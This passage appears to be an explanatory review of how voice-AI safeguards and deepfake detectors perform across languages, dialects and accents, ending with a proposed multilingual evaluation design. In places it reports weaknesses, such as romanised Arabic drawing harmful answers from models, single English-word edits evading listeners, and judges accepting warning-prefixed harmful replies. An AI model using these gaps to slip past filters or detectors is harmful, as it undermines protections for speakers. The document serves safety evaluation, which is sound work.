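In RedVox, Savoldi and colleagues used real voices to compare eight models' answers to native and non-native English speakers. They rated each answer, from best to worst, as safe, safe by accident, controversial or unsafe. Six models gave significantly worse answers to non-native speakers, but the difference was negligible for three of them and small for two others, Gemma 4 and Voxtral.

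GPT-realtime-2 showed the largest difference between its answers to native and non-native speakers, with an effect size of 0.346. An effect size of 0 means no difference, and 1 means that every answer to a non-native speaker ranked below every answer to a native speaker. The model gave non-native speakers more answers that were safe by accident, which suggests that it interpreted their speech less accurately. The difference does not necessarily mean that it helped them do anything more dangerous.

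Only 18 people recorded the English requests, and each recorded a small share of them. Native and non-native speakers therefore read largely different requests, and one or two strong accents could have affected the result. The non-native speakers were also researchers with good English, so people who speak it less well might fare worse.

Savoldi and colleagues contrast their result with an earlier study by Roh and colleagues (2025), which used synthetic voices and found strong accent effects. The synthetic voices may not fully explain the difference in results, because Roh and colleagues studied deliberate attempts to bypass safeguards, while RedVox uses plain requests.

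Tests with synthetic accents can make a model seem to treat speakers more or less equally than it does. If the generator weakens an accent, the treatment will seem more equal. *It's not a representation of me* (2025) examined this weakening, called accent levelling, in English voices from Speechify and ElevenLabs. Speechify levelled accents other than American and British less than ElevenLabs did, but ElevenLabs captured accents more accurately when cloning a particular voice. Participants often disagreed with the labels on voices meant to sound Indian, Australian or African. Those without American or British accents often said they felt excluded or misrepresented.

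A generator can also exaggerate an accent or add sounds that no real speaker makes. If the model fails because of those sounds, it will seem more biased than it is.

### How well generators speak a dialect

Speech generators can also reduce the differences between dialects, and common quality measures may even give them higher scores for it. *NADI 2026* (Sullivan, Talafha and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which systems had to read 4,001 sentences in the dialects of ten Arab countries. The only entry, based on OmniVoice, used a reference speaker of each dialect or of the closest available one. The organisers compared it with an older system, XTTS-v2, which used the same speaker for all ten.

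The older system, XTTS-v2, did better on average on all five automatic measures. Transcription software, for example, got 29 words in 100 wrong on its speech and 32 on the entry's. But when the organisers listened, they found that XTTS-v2 made every dialect sound much the same and close to standard Arabic. The transcription software also favours standard Arabic, so the entry may have scored worse because it sounded more like a dialect. In Moroccan Arabic, the entry scored slightly higher for naturalness, yet the software made twice as many errors on its speech as on XTTS-v2's. Sullivan and colleagues conclude that only human ratings could settle which system was better.

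In *ArFake* (Elsetohy, Ehab and colleagues, 2025), twelve native Arabic speakers rated how realistic synthetic speech from four free systems sounded in eight dialects. The best system, FishSpeech, averaged 3.72 out of 5, with 4.00 in Egyptian Arabic but only 2.92 in Emirati. The worst, VITS, averaged 1.70. Each system produced only one sentence per dialect, and most listeners apparently rated dialects other than their own, so the ratings are weak evidence of which dialects are hardest to fake. But they suggest that free software could already produce fairly convincing speech in some dialects in 2025.

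### Detectors tested dialect by dialect

Hoang and Le collected 993 hours of genuine Vietnamese speech by 1,262 people from YouTube. They used four cloning systems to make fakes and paired each fake with a genuine recording of the same person saying the same words. A detector therefore couldn't succeed just by recognising particular speakers or sentences. The table shows the equal error rates of five detectors, all trained on data that included Vietnamese.

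| Detector | South | North | Central | Southwest | Overseas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADF-XLS-R-2B | 13.7% | 14.4% | 13.1% | 14.4% | 13.4% |
| DFA-1B | 16.6% | 18.3% | 17.5% | 28.7% | 26.9% |
| DFA-500M | 21.0% | 21.7% | 22.3% | 33.2% | 28.3% |
| ADF-W2V2-L | 31.2% | 32.0% | 33.3% | 35.5% | 14.2% |
| ADF-MMS-300M | 52.3% | 50.4% | 49.7% | 50.5% | 48.8% |

As with languages, the hardest dialect depends on the detector. The two DFA detectors did much worse on Southwest and overseas speakers, but ADF-W2V2-L did far better on overseas speakers than on any other group. For most detectors, Central Vietnamese was no harder than the two main dialects, although it made up only 2 per cent of the recordings.

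ADF-XLS-R-2B's steady average across dialects misleadingly makes it look like the fairest detector. It detected fakes from three of the cloning systems almost perfectly and did no better than guessing on those from the fourth, MiniMax, so dialect could make little difference to its results on any of them.

Hoang and Le warn that the differences may come partly from recording conditions or from the particular speakers. The Southwest group has only 30 speakers and the overseas group only 39. The researchers also removed background noise from the genuine recordings, which can make a detector label real speech as fake.

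Elsetohy and colleagues trained a detector on seven Arabic dialects and tested it on an eighth, repeating this for each dialect. Accuracy on the excluded dialect ranged from 88.5 per cent, for Palestinian Arabic, to 93.5 per cent. When the training data included all eight dialects, accuracy was 96.9 per cent, so excluding a dialect seems to have lowered accuracy by about 3 to 8 percentage points. A detector trained only on standard Arabic could lose more accuracy, since this one was trained on seven other dialects.

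A 2026 competition called ArA-DF tested detectors on unfamiliar Arabic dialects in one track and on unfamiliar recording conditions in another. The organisers' baseline had an equal error rate of 14.5 per cent in the dialect track and 27.1 per cent in the recording-conditions track. Farhadipour, Vukovic and Motlicek (2026) combined several detectors and reduced these rates to 2.0 and 1.0 per cent, but placed sixth in the dialect track (*UZH-CL at ArA-DF 2026*).

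The dialect track may have tested more than dialect. One of Farhadipour and colleagues' detectors had an error rate of 9.3 per cent on it. When they added noise, echoes and other distortions to the same training recordings, the rate fell to 3.0 per cent, although the distortions contained no new information about dialects. Training on a larger collection of Arabic speech did not reduce it further. On familiar material, the version trained without distortions had the lower error rate, 0.04 per cent compared with 0.22, so a developer who tested only on such material would have chosen the version that did worse on the dialect track.

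There is less evidence on how accents affect detectors. *Towards Trustworthy Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) cites a study in which detectors' performance varied by accent and language, and the gaps grew when the training data was unbalanced. *Gender Fairness in Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) says that researchers rarely report how errors are distributed between groups of speakers. No published test seems to compare detectors across Chinese dialects. The Vietnamese and Arabic studies did not test consent checks, blocked-voice lists or watermarks, so any claim about how dialect affects those safeguards is an inference.

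### What a test in standard Arabic would miss

Arabic speakers use the standard language for broadcast news and official speeches, and a dialect in daily life. Test material is often in the standard language. *ArVoice* (Toyin, Marew and colleagues, 2025), for example, suggests deepfake detection as one use for its 83.5 hours of standard Arabic speech in 11 voices. A bank could test a detector on these recordings and truthfully report a good result for Arabic, but that would be little evidence of how well the detector works on a customer phoning from Tunis and speaking Tunisian dialect.

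That customer's speech would also be harder to transcribe. Sullivan and colleagues degraded recordings of dialect speech to imitate a very poor connection. Whisper got 81 words in 100 wrong, and the best system in the competition got 43 wrong. The test was harsher than a traditional phone line, which carries frequencies up to about 3,400 hertz, because it removed all sound above 2,000 hertz. But on other recordings from six countries, which the organisers had not degraded, Whisper still got 58 words in 100 wrong and the best system got 44 wrong.

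Some of these errors are only differences in spelling. Arabic dialects have no standard spelling, so a transcript a native speaker would accept can count as wrong. These differences can still be a problem for a content filter, which has to recognise a dangerous word however the transcription software spells it. Measured error rates also depend on the scoring method and the software version. Elsetohy and colleagues measured 94 errors per 100 words for Whisper on ordinary recordings from the same collection, more than Sullivan and colleagues found on degraded ones.

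A company could try to identify a caller's dialect first, then use transcription software or a threshold suited to it. The organisers' dialect identifier was right 81 per cent of the time on recordings like those it was trained on, but only 29 per cent of the time on new ones. The best competitor reached 56 per cent. At these error rates, many callers would get settings meant for another dialect.

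### Switching languages mid-sentence

The caller from Tunis may also use French or English words. How often people switch languages varies with the speakers and the situation. *Tell me Habibi, is it Real or Fake?* (Kuckreja, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) cites one collection of Egyptian Arabic in which 63 per cent of utterances included a switch, and another Arabic-English collection in which about 19 per cent did. According to *Code-Switching Detection via Language-Selective Dimensions in Speech Foundation Models* (2026), large multilingual collections often contain few mixed-language utterances, and the larger tests of mixed speech rely mainly on recordings of read or synthetic speech.

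In Sullivan and colleagues' competition, Whisper got 89 words in 100 wrong when transcribing Tunisian talks and podcasts with frequent French and English. The best three systems, which used different models, all got between 14 and 15 wrong. Developers could therefore greatly improve transcript filters for Tunisian callers by adapting the transcription software to this kind of speech.

The effect of mixed-language speech on detectors seems to depend on which system generated the fake. Nearly half of Hoang and Le's Vietnamese material includes English, with about three English words in a typical mixed segment. Mixing in English consistently raised the DFA detectors' error rates for South and Southwest speakers, by up to 7.1 percentage points, when the fakes came from MiniMax, the only commercial system they used. Fakes from the free systems did not show the same pattern. Hoang and Le suggest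 that MiniMax joins the two languages more smoothly, but they did not test this explanation.

People have trouble with mixed speech too. Kuckreja and colleagues made fake videos by changing a few words of what someone said, sometimes replacing an Arabic word with one from English or another dialect. Nineteen people, 15 of them native Arabic speakers, watched 20 videos and correctly judged whether a video was real or fake only 60 per cent of the time. When the altered word was English, 85 per cent of participants missed the fake. The researchers suggest that this is because cloning works better in English and because a speaker's tone naturally changes when switching languages, which makes a change in the voice less suspicious. An audio detector they tested also did worse on mixed speech than on Arabic alone.

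Because there were only 20 videos, the 85 per cent figure must be based on a handful of clips. It still points to a risk that tests with wholly synthetic recordings would miss. A fraudster may need to change only one word of a genuine message, such as the name of a bank or the amount of a payment, and in many conversations that word would already be in English.

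## What a representative evaluation would need

No published test covers several voice safeguards in a range of low-resource languages and dialects. But the parts for such a test exist, including free cloning software for hundreds of languages and methods for telling refusals from misunderstandings. An outside tester, such as a government institute or a university group, could combine them to check whether a product's safeguards work as well in Hausa or Welsh as in English.

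### Choosing languages and dialects

Twelve languages would cover several language families and very different amounts of data, and the tester could hire native speakers of each. Some should be widely spoken, because a failure in a large language affects more people. But the largest languages mostly have plenty of data, so the tester also needs some that have very little. The list should also include well-resourced languages besides English. Otherwise, a safeguard that fails everywhere outside English could seem to fail for lack of data.

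Language family matters because detectors tend to make more errors in languages unlike those in their training data. At least one generator has to support every language, or the tester can't hold it fixed. Past misuse shows where a failure is most likely to do harm soon. One possible set is:

| Language | Family | Varieties to record | Main reason to include it |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | Indo-European | American, Indian and Nigerian accents | Reference for every comparison |
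| Mandarin | Sino-Tibetan | Beijing, Sichuan | Well resourced but unlike English |
| Arabic | Afro-Asiatic | Standard, Egyptian, Sudanese, Tunisian | Large dialect differences, fakes in Sudan's war |
| Hindi | Indo-European | Hindi alone, Hindi mixed with English | Weak content filter results |
| Tamil | Dravidian | Indian, Sri Lankan | Disputed political recordings |
| Vietnamese | Austroasiatic | North, South, Southwest | Dialect gaps in some detectors |
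| Indonesian | Austronesian | Jakarta, Java | Detectors disagree sharply |
| Swahili | Niger-Congo | Kenyan, Tanzanian | Widely spoken, no published OpenAI consent phrase |
| Hausa | Afro-Asiatic | Nigeria, Niger | Related to Arabic but with far less data |
| Slovak | Indo-European | Western, Eastern | Disputed election recording |
| Welsh | Indo-European | North, South | Detectors disagree sharply |
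| Quechua | Quechuan | Ayacucho, Chimborazo | Millions of speakers, little recorded speech |

OmniVoice supports all twelve languages, though not necessarily every variety. For Quechua, Zhu and colleagues had about 10 hours of training speech from Chimborazo in Ecuador but almost none from Ayacucho in Peru. Native speakers would have to confirm that its Ayacucho Quechua is intelligible before anyone used it in a test. The model by Xu and colleagues could serve as a second generator for any of its 30 languages that are on the list.

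The tester's list should include languages that the developer has not prepared for. Yong and colleagues observe that red teaming mostly covers the languages used in the last stages of a model's training. The report on Meta's Llama 3, for example, gives red-teaming results for eight languages. Indonesian was not one of them, but other developers have since adapted the model to it.

These twelve languages are not a random sample, so a safeguard's average result on them would not estimate its performance across the world's thousands of languages. A developer that knew the twelve could also tune its product for them. To make that harder, the tester could replace two or three each year with languages drawn at random from those the developer claims the product supports.

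### Testing every safeguard in every language

Testing five safeguards in twelve languages involves 60 combinations. Each needs its own result, so that readers don't mistake a test of refusals for a test of watermarks. Each also needs trials in which the safeguard should act and trials in which it should not.

| Safeguard | Should stop or flag | Should let through |
|---|---|---|
| Consent check | A stranger or a clone reading the phrase | The rightful speaker, including one whose sample is in another language |
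| Refusal | A request to imitate a named politician | A request to read the same text in a preset voice |
| Content filter | A spoken threat or scam script | A news report that uses the same words |
| Watermark check | Audio from the product | Genuine speech and audio from products without the watermark |
| Detector | Cloned speech | Genuine speech by the same person |

Blocked-voice lists and output voice classifiers also compare voices, but their thresholds and reference recordings may differ from those of a consent check. Each one that a product has adds another twelve combinations.

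For each combination, the tester could report one of four results: untested, worse than English, no worse than English, or inconclusive because the test was too small.

### Separating language from other causes

Detectors need the most careful comparison, because so many things besides language affect them. The tester could proceed as follows:

1. Record at least 40 people in each language, and ask those who are bilingual to record in English too.
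2. Clone each voice with the same generator in every language, and have the clone say sentences that the person also recorded.
3. Send the genuine and cloned versions over a phone line and through a messaging app, and keep a clean copy of each.
4. Repeat the cloning with a second generator.

This design avoids two weaknesses of the collection by Borodin and colleagues, which often uses different generators for different languages and includes no genuine speech.

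*ShiftySpeech* (2025) used the same cloning program, XTTS, to generate fakes in every language, and trained one set of detectors on English and another on Chinese. The detectors trained on Chinese did better in new languages, but with both sets, Russian fakes were harder to detect than Polish and Italian ones. The choice of generator can't explain that pattern because it was the same for all three languages, but differences in the speakers or recordings might.

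Using many speakers reduces that risk. *Synthetic Speech Attribution via Prototypical Networks* (2026) tested software that identifies which generator made a fake. To compare languages fairly, the researchers measured each one against English fakes from the same generators. They concluded that much of the apparent language gap came from having too few speakers in the training data. However, matching generators can rule out some languages, and four of their 38 had no usable generators left after filtering.

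The speakers should also vary in age, gender and manner of speaking. *FairSSD* (2024) examined six detectors for bias in how often they flagged genuine speech as synthetic, including speech from people who stutter or have other speech impairments. If the Hausa recordings came mainly from students and the Welsh ones from retired people, a difference caused by age could be mistaken for one caused by language.

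The competition run by Xie and colleagues is a useful model for the channels. Its genuine speech included recordings from mobile phones, smart glasses and cars, and the organisers added noise, echo and compression to the test material. They still counted genuine recordings as genuine after compression or replay through a loudspeaker. If a tester sent only the fakes through a messaging app, the test might measure whether the detector recognises the app's effect on the audio rather than fake speech.

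### Writing requests and judging the answers

Tests of refusals and content filters need requests that a local person might make. In Kenya, a fraudster might try to clone the voice of a victim's relative to ask for money through M-Pesa, the mobile payment service. A literal translation of an American gift-card scam would be less realistic, and the model might respond to it differently.

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* describes a joint exercise by government institutes in which one Telugu prompt asked about the family of a man in Yokohama. The model gave an incoherent reply about the film industry, and it is hard to say whether the Japanese names or the model's poor Telugu caused this. The institutes recommend adapting names, places and literary references to each culture.

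Laws also vary from place to place. The institutes' Cantonese prompts were in the Hong Kong dialect, but the reviewers judged the answers by Canadian law and the culture of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt was meant to test whether the model would help infringe the copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but that copyright had already expired in Canada. The tester should therefore choose a place and an audience before anyone writes the prompts.

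Half of the requests could have the same meaning in every language, so that results are comparable, and native speakers could write the other half from scratch. The tester should report results for the two halves separately, because the requests written from scratch may be harder in some languages than in others.

Some requests should mix languages, as many people do. For services that accept typed text, the tester should also vary the spelling. Yong and colleagues cite a study in which language models that were safe in standard Arabic script gave harmful answers when Arabic was written in Latin letters, as many Arabic speakers do online. A cloning service's filter might have the same weakness.

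#### Checking the automatic judge

*How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) notes that reviewers who know several languages are expensive and hard to find, so researchers often use an AI model to judge answers. But the judge may be less accurate in some languages. In the institutes' exercise, it disagreed with human reviewers on 18.9 per cent of answers in Japanese and 15.0 per cent in Telugu, and on more than 5 per cent in six of the ten languages. Errors of that size could hide a real difference of 5 percentage points between languages, or make one appear where none exists.

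The most common cause was an answer that opened with a warning and then gave harmful information, which the judge often accepted. Refusals can also be hard to recognise. In French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi, the models tended to avoid a direct "no" because it would be impolite, so a search for phrases like "I can't help" would miss many refusals.

Native speakers should therefore check a sample of the judge's verdicts in every language. For *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* (2025), native speakers labelled 100 answers in each of nine languages. Agreement ranged from 0.70 in Bengali to 0.86 in English, where 1 is perfect. The judge was also more accurate when given answers in the original language than in English translation.

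A random sample of 100 answers may be too small. If 5 per cent of the answers are unsafe, the sample will contain only about five unsafe ones, too few to show how many the judge misses. The tester should add more answers that the judge called unsafe or borderline, and ones it called safe that begin with a warning, then correct for these additions when calculating the overall rate.

Native speakers could translate the same 100 answers into every language to test whether the judge rates them consistently. If the judge labels an answer unsafe in English but safe in Hausa, it is unreliable, unless the reviewers agree that the meaning or local context has changed.

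Misunderstandings need their own label, as in RedVox, so that the tester can report results with and without them. The institutes added a "not applicable" label for unusual cases and found more meaningless or off-topic answers in Farsi, Telugu and Swahili. They ran the tests only once in most languages, but a model can answer the same request differently each time, so the tester should repeat at least some requests.

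### How many trials the test needs

A short test without failures is weak evidence that a safeguard is reliable. A safeguard that fails 10 per cent of the time has about a 4 per cent chance of completing 30 trials without a failure, so that result is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 10 per cent. If there are no failures in 300 trials, the upper limit falls to about 1 per cent.

Comparing two languages takes more trials. Suppose a model gives unsafe answers to 5 per cent of harmful requests in English and 10 per cent in Hausa. A standard formula gives the number of trials needed in each language, where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two failure rates:

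*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 limits the risk of reporting a nonexistent difference to 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real one. With rates of 0.05 and 0.10, the result is 7.84 × 0.1375 ÷ 0.0025, or about 430.

Showing that a safeguard is no worse in Hausa takes a different calculation, based on the largest difference the tester would accept. The last two rows of the table assume that the true failure rate is 5 per cent in both languages.

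| What the tester wants to show | Trials per language |
|---|---|
| Failure rate below about 10%, with no failures seen | 30 |
| Failure rate below about 1%, with no failures seen | 300 |
| An increase from 5% in English to 10% | 430 |
| No more than 5 percentage points worse than English | 235 |
| No more than 2 percentage points worse than English | 1,470 |

At 430 trials for each of the 60 combinations, the evaluation needs about 26,000 trials in which the safeguard should act. Measuring false alarms equally well doubles the total to about 52,000. The evaluation can use far fewer recordings than trials, because the same genuine clip can test a detector, a watermark check and a voice comparison. Once the clips exist, software can run most of the trials with little effort, but refusal trials take more work because people have to check some of the answers.

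Poor comprehension and dialect differences can both increase the number of trials needed. If a model understands only 60 per cent of the requests in a language, the tester needs about 720 requests to get 430 that it understood. Splitting 430 Arabic trials among four varieties leaves about 108 for each, which is enough to distinguish a failure rate of 5 per cent from one of about 17 per cent, but not from one of 10 per cent. A claim about Tunisian Arabic as precise as the one about English would need 430 trials in Tunisian Arabic alone.

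Repeated trials with the same speaker also provide less information than trials with different speakers. If results for the same person are even slightly alike (a correlation of 0.05), 430 recordings from 20 people provide only about as much information as 210 independent ones, while 430 from 43 people provide about as much as 300. Recruiting 43 people in each of twelve languages would require about 500 volunteers, ten times as many as took part in RedVox.

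#### Reporting the worst result

The test report should give both error rates for every language, separately for each detector, because the hardest language varies between detectors. Yong and colleagues recommend publishing the worst score alongside the average. They also want developers to warn speakers when a product has had no safety training in their language, so that those speakers can decide whether to use it.

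The worst score will usually look somewhat worse than the safeguard's true performance. If a safeguard's true failure rate were 5 per cent in all twelve languages, chance would typically push the highest measured rate to nearly 7 per cent. Comparing eleven languages with English on five safeguards makes 55 comparisons, and about three of them would appear to show a difference even if none existed. The tester should therefore repeat the worst results with new recordings before publishing them as failures.

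### What to cut when money is short

A tester who can't run 26,000 trials could start with 30 for each combination, or 1,800 in all, plus the same number to measure false alarms. This would miss small differences but would almost certainly reveal a collapse as severe as the detector aasist3's in Welsh. The tester could then run more trials where the first round found failures, or where a failure would do the most harm.

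There is evidence that generators and recordings affect detectors more than language does, so testers have good reason to spend part of the budget on varying them. A single test can cover all three factors. With two generators and three channels, 432 fakes in a language can be divided into six groups of 72, one for each combination of generator and channel. All 432 count towards the result for the language, 216 towards each generator and 144 towards each channel. Each group of 72 is also large enough to reveal a severe failure that occurs only with one generator on a phone line.

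If the number of languages still has to come down, related languages are the obvious ones to cut, though one can't always stand in for another. In *BabelFake*, detectors' results in Italian, French and Spanish were strongly correlated, so testing one of the three might be enough. But Russian and Polish are both Slavic, and in *ShiftySpeech* one was among the harder languages and the other among the easier ones.

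Watermark tests could stay at 30 trials per language, since language seems to matter less for watermarks. Tests of refusals and content filters should keep the full set of languages, because these safeguards depend on words and nobody has shown that generators or channels affect them more than language does. The evaluation should keep matched genuine recordings even on a tight budget, because without them it can't measure a detector's false alarms.

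### Protecting the people who lend their voices

Recordings published for testing could be used to train better voice-cloning models. Zhu and colleagues trained OmniVoice on about 50 public collections, including Common Voice and ArVoice, although ArVoice had been suggested for use in deepfake detection. Developers could also train their safeguards on the test recordings, which would raise their scores without making the safeguards better in general. Recordings of people reading a fixed consent phrase are especially risky, because a fraudster could play one back to pass the real consent check.

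Many volunteers are also reluctant to release recordings of harmful requests. Half of RedVox's 52 contributors declined to have theirs published. When Savoldi and colleagues surveyed the contributors, 61.5 per cent said they were uncomfortable or very uncomfortable with releasing recordings of harmful content. They were much more comfortable releasing the same content as text, with an average rating of at least 4 out of 5. Judging from the percentages, 39 people answered the survey.

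Of the researchers who recorded the requests, 56.4 per cent said that speaking them aloud made them feel more responsible for the content than writing them did, and another 23.1 per cent said it probably did. Asked whether they worried about someone recognising their voice, 43.6 per cent said yes and 17.9 per cent said probably. Some had trouble finding a private place to record. These researchers all understood the purpose of the work, so a farmer or teacher asked to say the same things might be even more reluctant.

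Savoldi and colleagues took several precautions that other testers could copy. They gave each person only about 30 to 40 items, let people skip any item or withdraw later, and asked for consent to publication separately from consent to take part. These precautions protect volunteers but make the test more expensive. If half the volunteers decline publication, a public test needs about twice as many recordings.

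#### Masking the voice

Among RedVox respondents, 48.7 per cent wanted technology to anonymize their voices. Wang, Pine and Geng (2026), in *Exploring Cross-Lingual Voice Conversion Methods for Anonymizing Low-Resource Text-to-Speech*, tried this for two Indigenous languages in Canada, nêhiyawêwin (Plains Cree) and SENĆOTEN. They work with communities that want text-to-speech software for teaching. Because people in such communities often know the speakers who made the recordings, the software's mistakes could damage a speaker's reputation as a language expert, and a scam in that person's voice would be more convincing.

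The researchers had about eight hours of nêhiyawêwin from eight speakers and four hours of SENĆOTEN from two. They tried to make the software speak these languages in the voices of English speakers, and measured how similar the result was to the original speaker. For nêhiyawêwin, they also checked for a foreign accent using a language-identification program. The table shows the program's average confidence that the speech was nêhiyawêwin.

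| Method for nêhiyawêwin | Similarity to original speaker | Confidence in language |
|---|---|---|
| No masking | 0.87 | 0.67 |
| Trained with English, languages labelled | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| Trained with English, languages not labelled | 0.52 | 0.003 |
| Ready-made voice conversion (SeedVC v2) | 0.52–0.54 | 0.02–0.17 |

The methods that hid the speaker best also gave the speech a strong English accent or lowered its quality. Labelling the languages during training preserved the accent but hid the speaker less well. In SENĆOTEN, this reduced similarity only from 0.87 to 0.69. Wang and colleagues had too few speakers to ask people to rate the results, so nobody knows whether neighbours would still recognise the voices.

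Masked speech would work best for testing refusals and content filters, which mainly requires the words and a natural accent. It would not work for testing consent checks, because masking removes the voice they have to compare. It also could not serve as genuine speech in a detector test, because software has altered it and a detector might be right to flag it.

#### Leaving control with the community

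Wang and colleagues published their code but not their trained models, which remain the sole property of the communities. First Nations organisations in Canada promote a similar approach called OCAP (ownership, control, access and possession). In New Zealand, the Māori broadcaster Te Hiku Media regards itself as the guardian, not the owner, of the recordings people give it, and its licence aims to keep the benefits with Māori.

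The argument for community control over recordings is that individual consent doesn't protect everyone affected. When a language has few recorded speakers, one person's decision to publish recordings can make it possible to clone speech in that language, which affects everyone who speaks it. Communities may also want a say when companies build products from their language and sell them back to the community. If communities controlled the recordings, they could allow their use in a safety test but forbid anyone to train a speech generator on them.

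A community that controls access to its speech data bears part of the cost, because it needs secure storage and staff to review requests. Outside researchers can't easily repeat a test on data they can't obtain, and a developer may avoid negotiating for access by not testing the language at all. It can also be unclear who should decide on access. A school board or a tribal government may be able to represent the speakers of a small language, but no single organisation represents the tens of millions of people who speak Hausa.

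#### Testing on a closed platform

Another option is for a trusted organisation to keep the recordings, run developers' models on them and publish only the scores. Savoldi and colleagues write that such a platform would have offered stronger privacy and let them use all of their recordings, but that they had no long-term funding for one. This arrangement would also make it harder for developers to train on the test recordings.

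Someone has to pay for the platform's computers and staff for years, and the public has to trust scores it can't reproduce. The platform could publish a small sample from speakers who agree, so that outsiders can at least judge the quality of the recordings. It could also let a community keep its recordings on its own server, run the models there and release only the results.

That arrangement suits detectors and models that developers are willing to hand over. It doesn't fully protect speakers in tests of commercial voice assistants that run only on a company's servers, because the company must receive each recording for its assistant to answer. Speakers would then depend on a contract requiring the company to delete the audio and not train on it.
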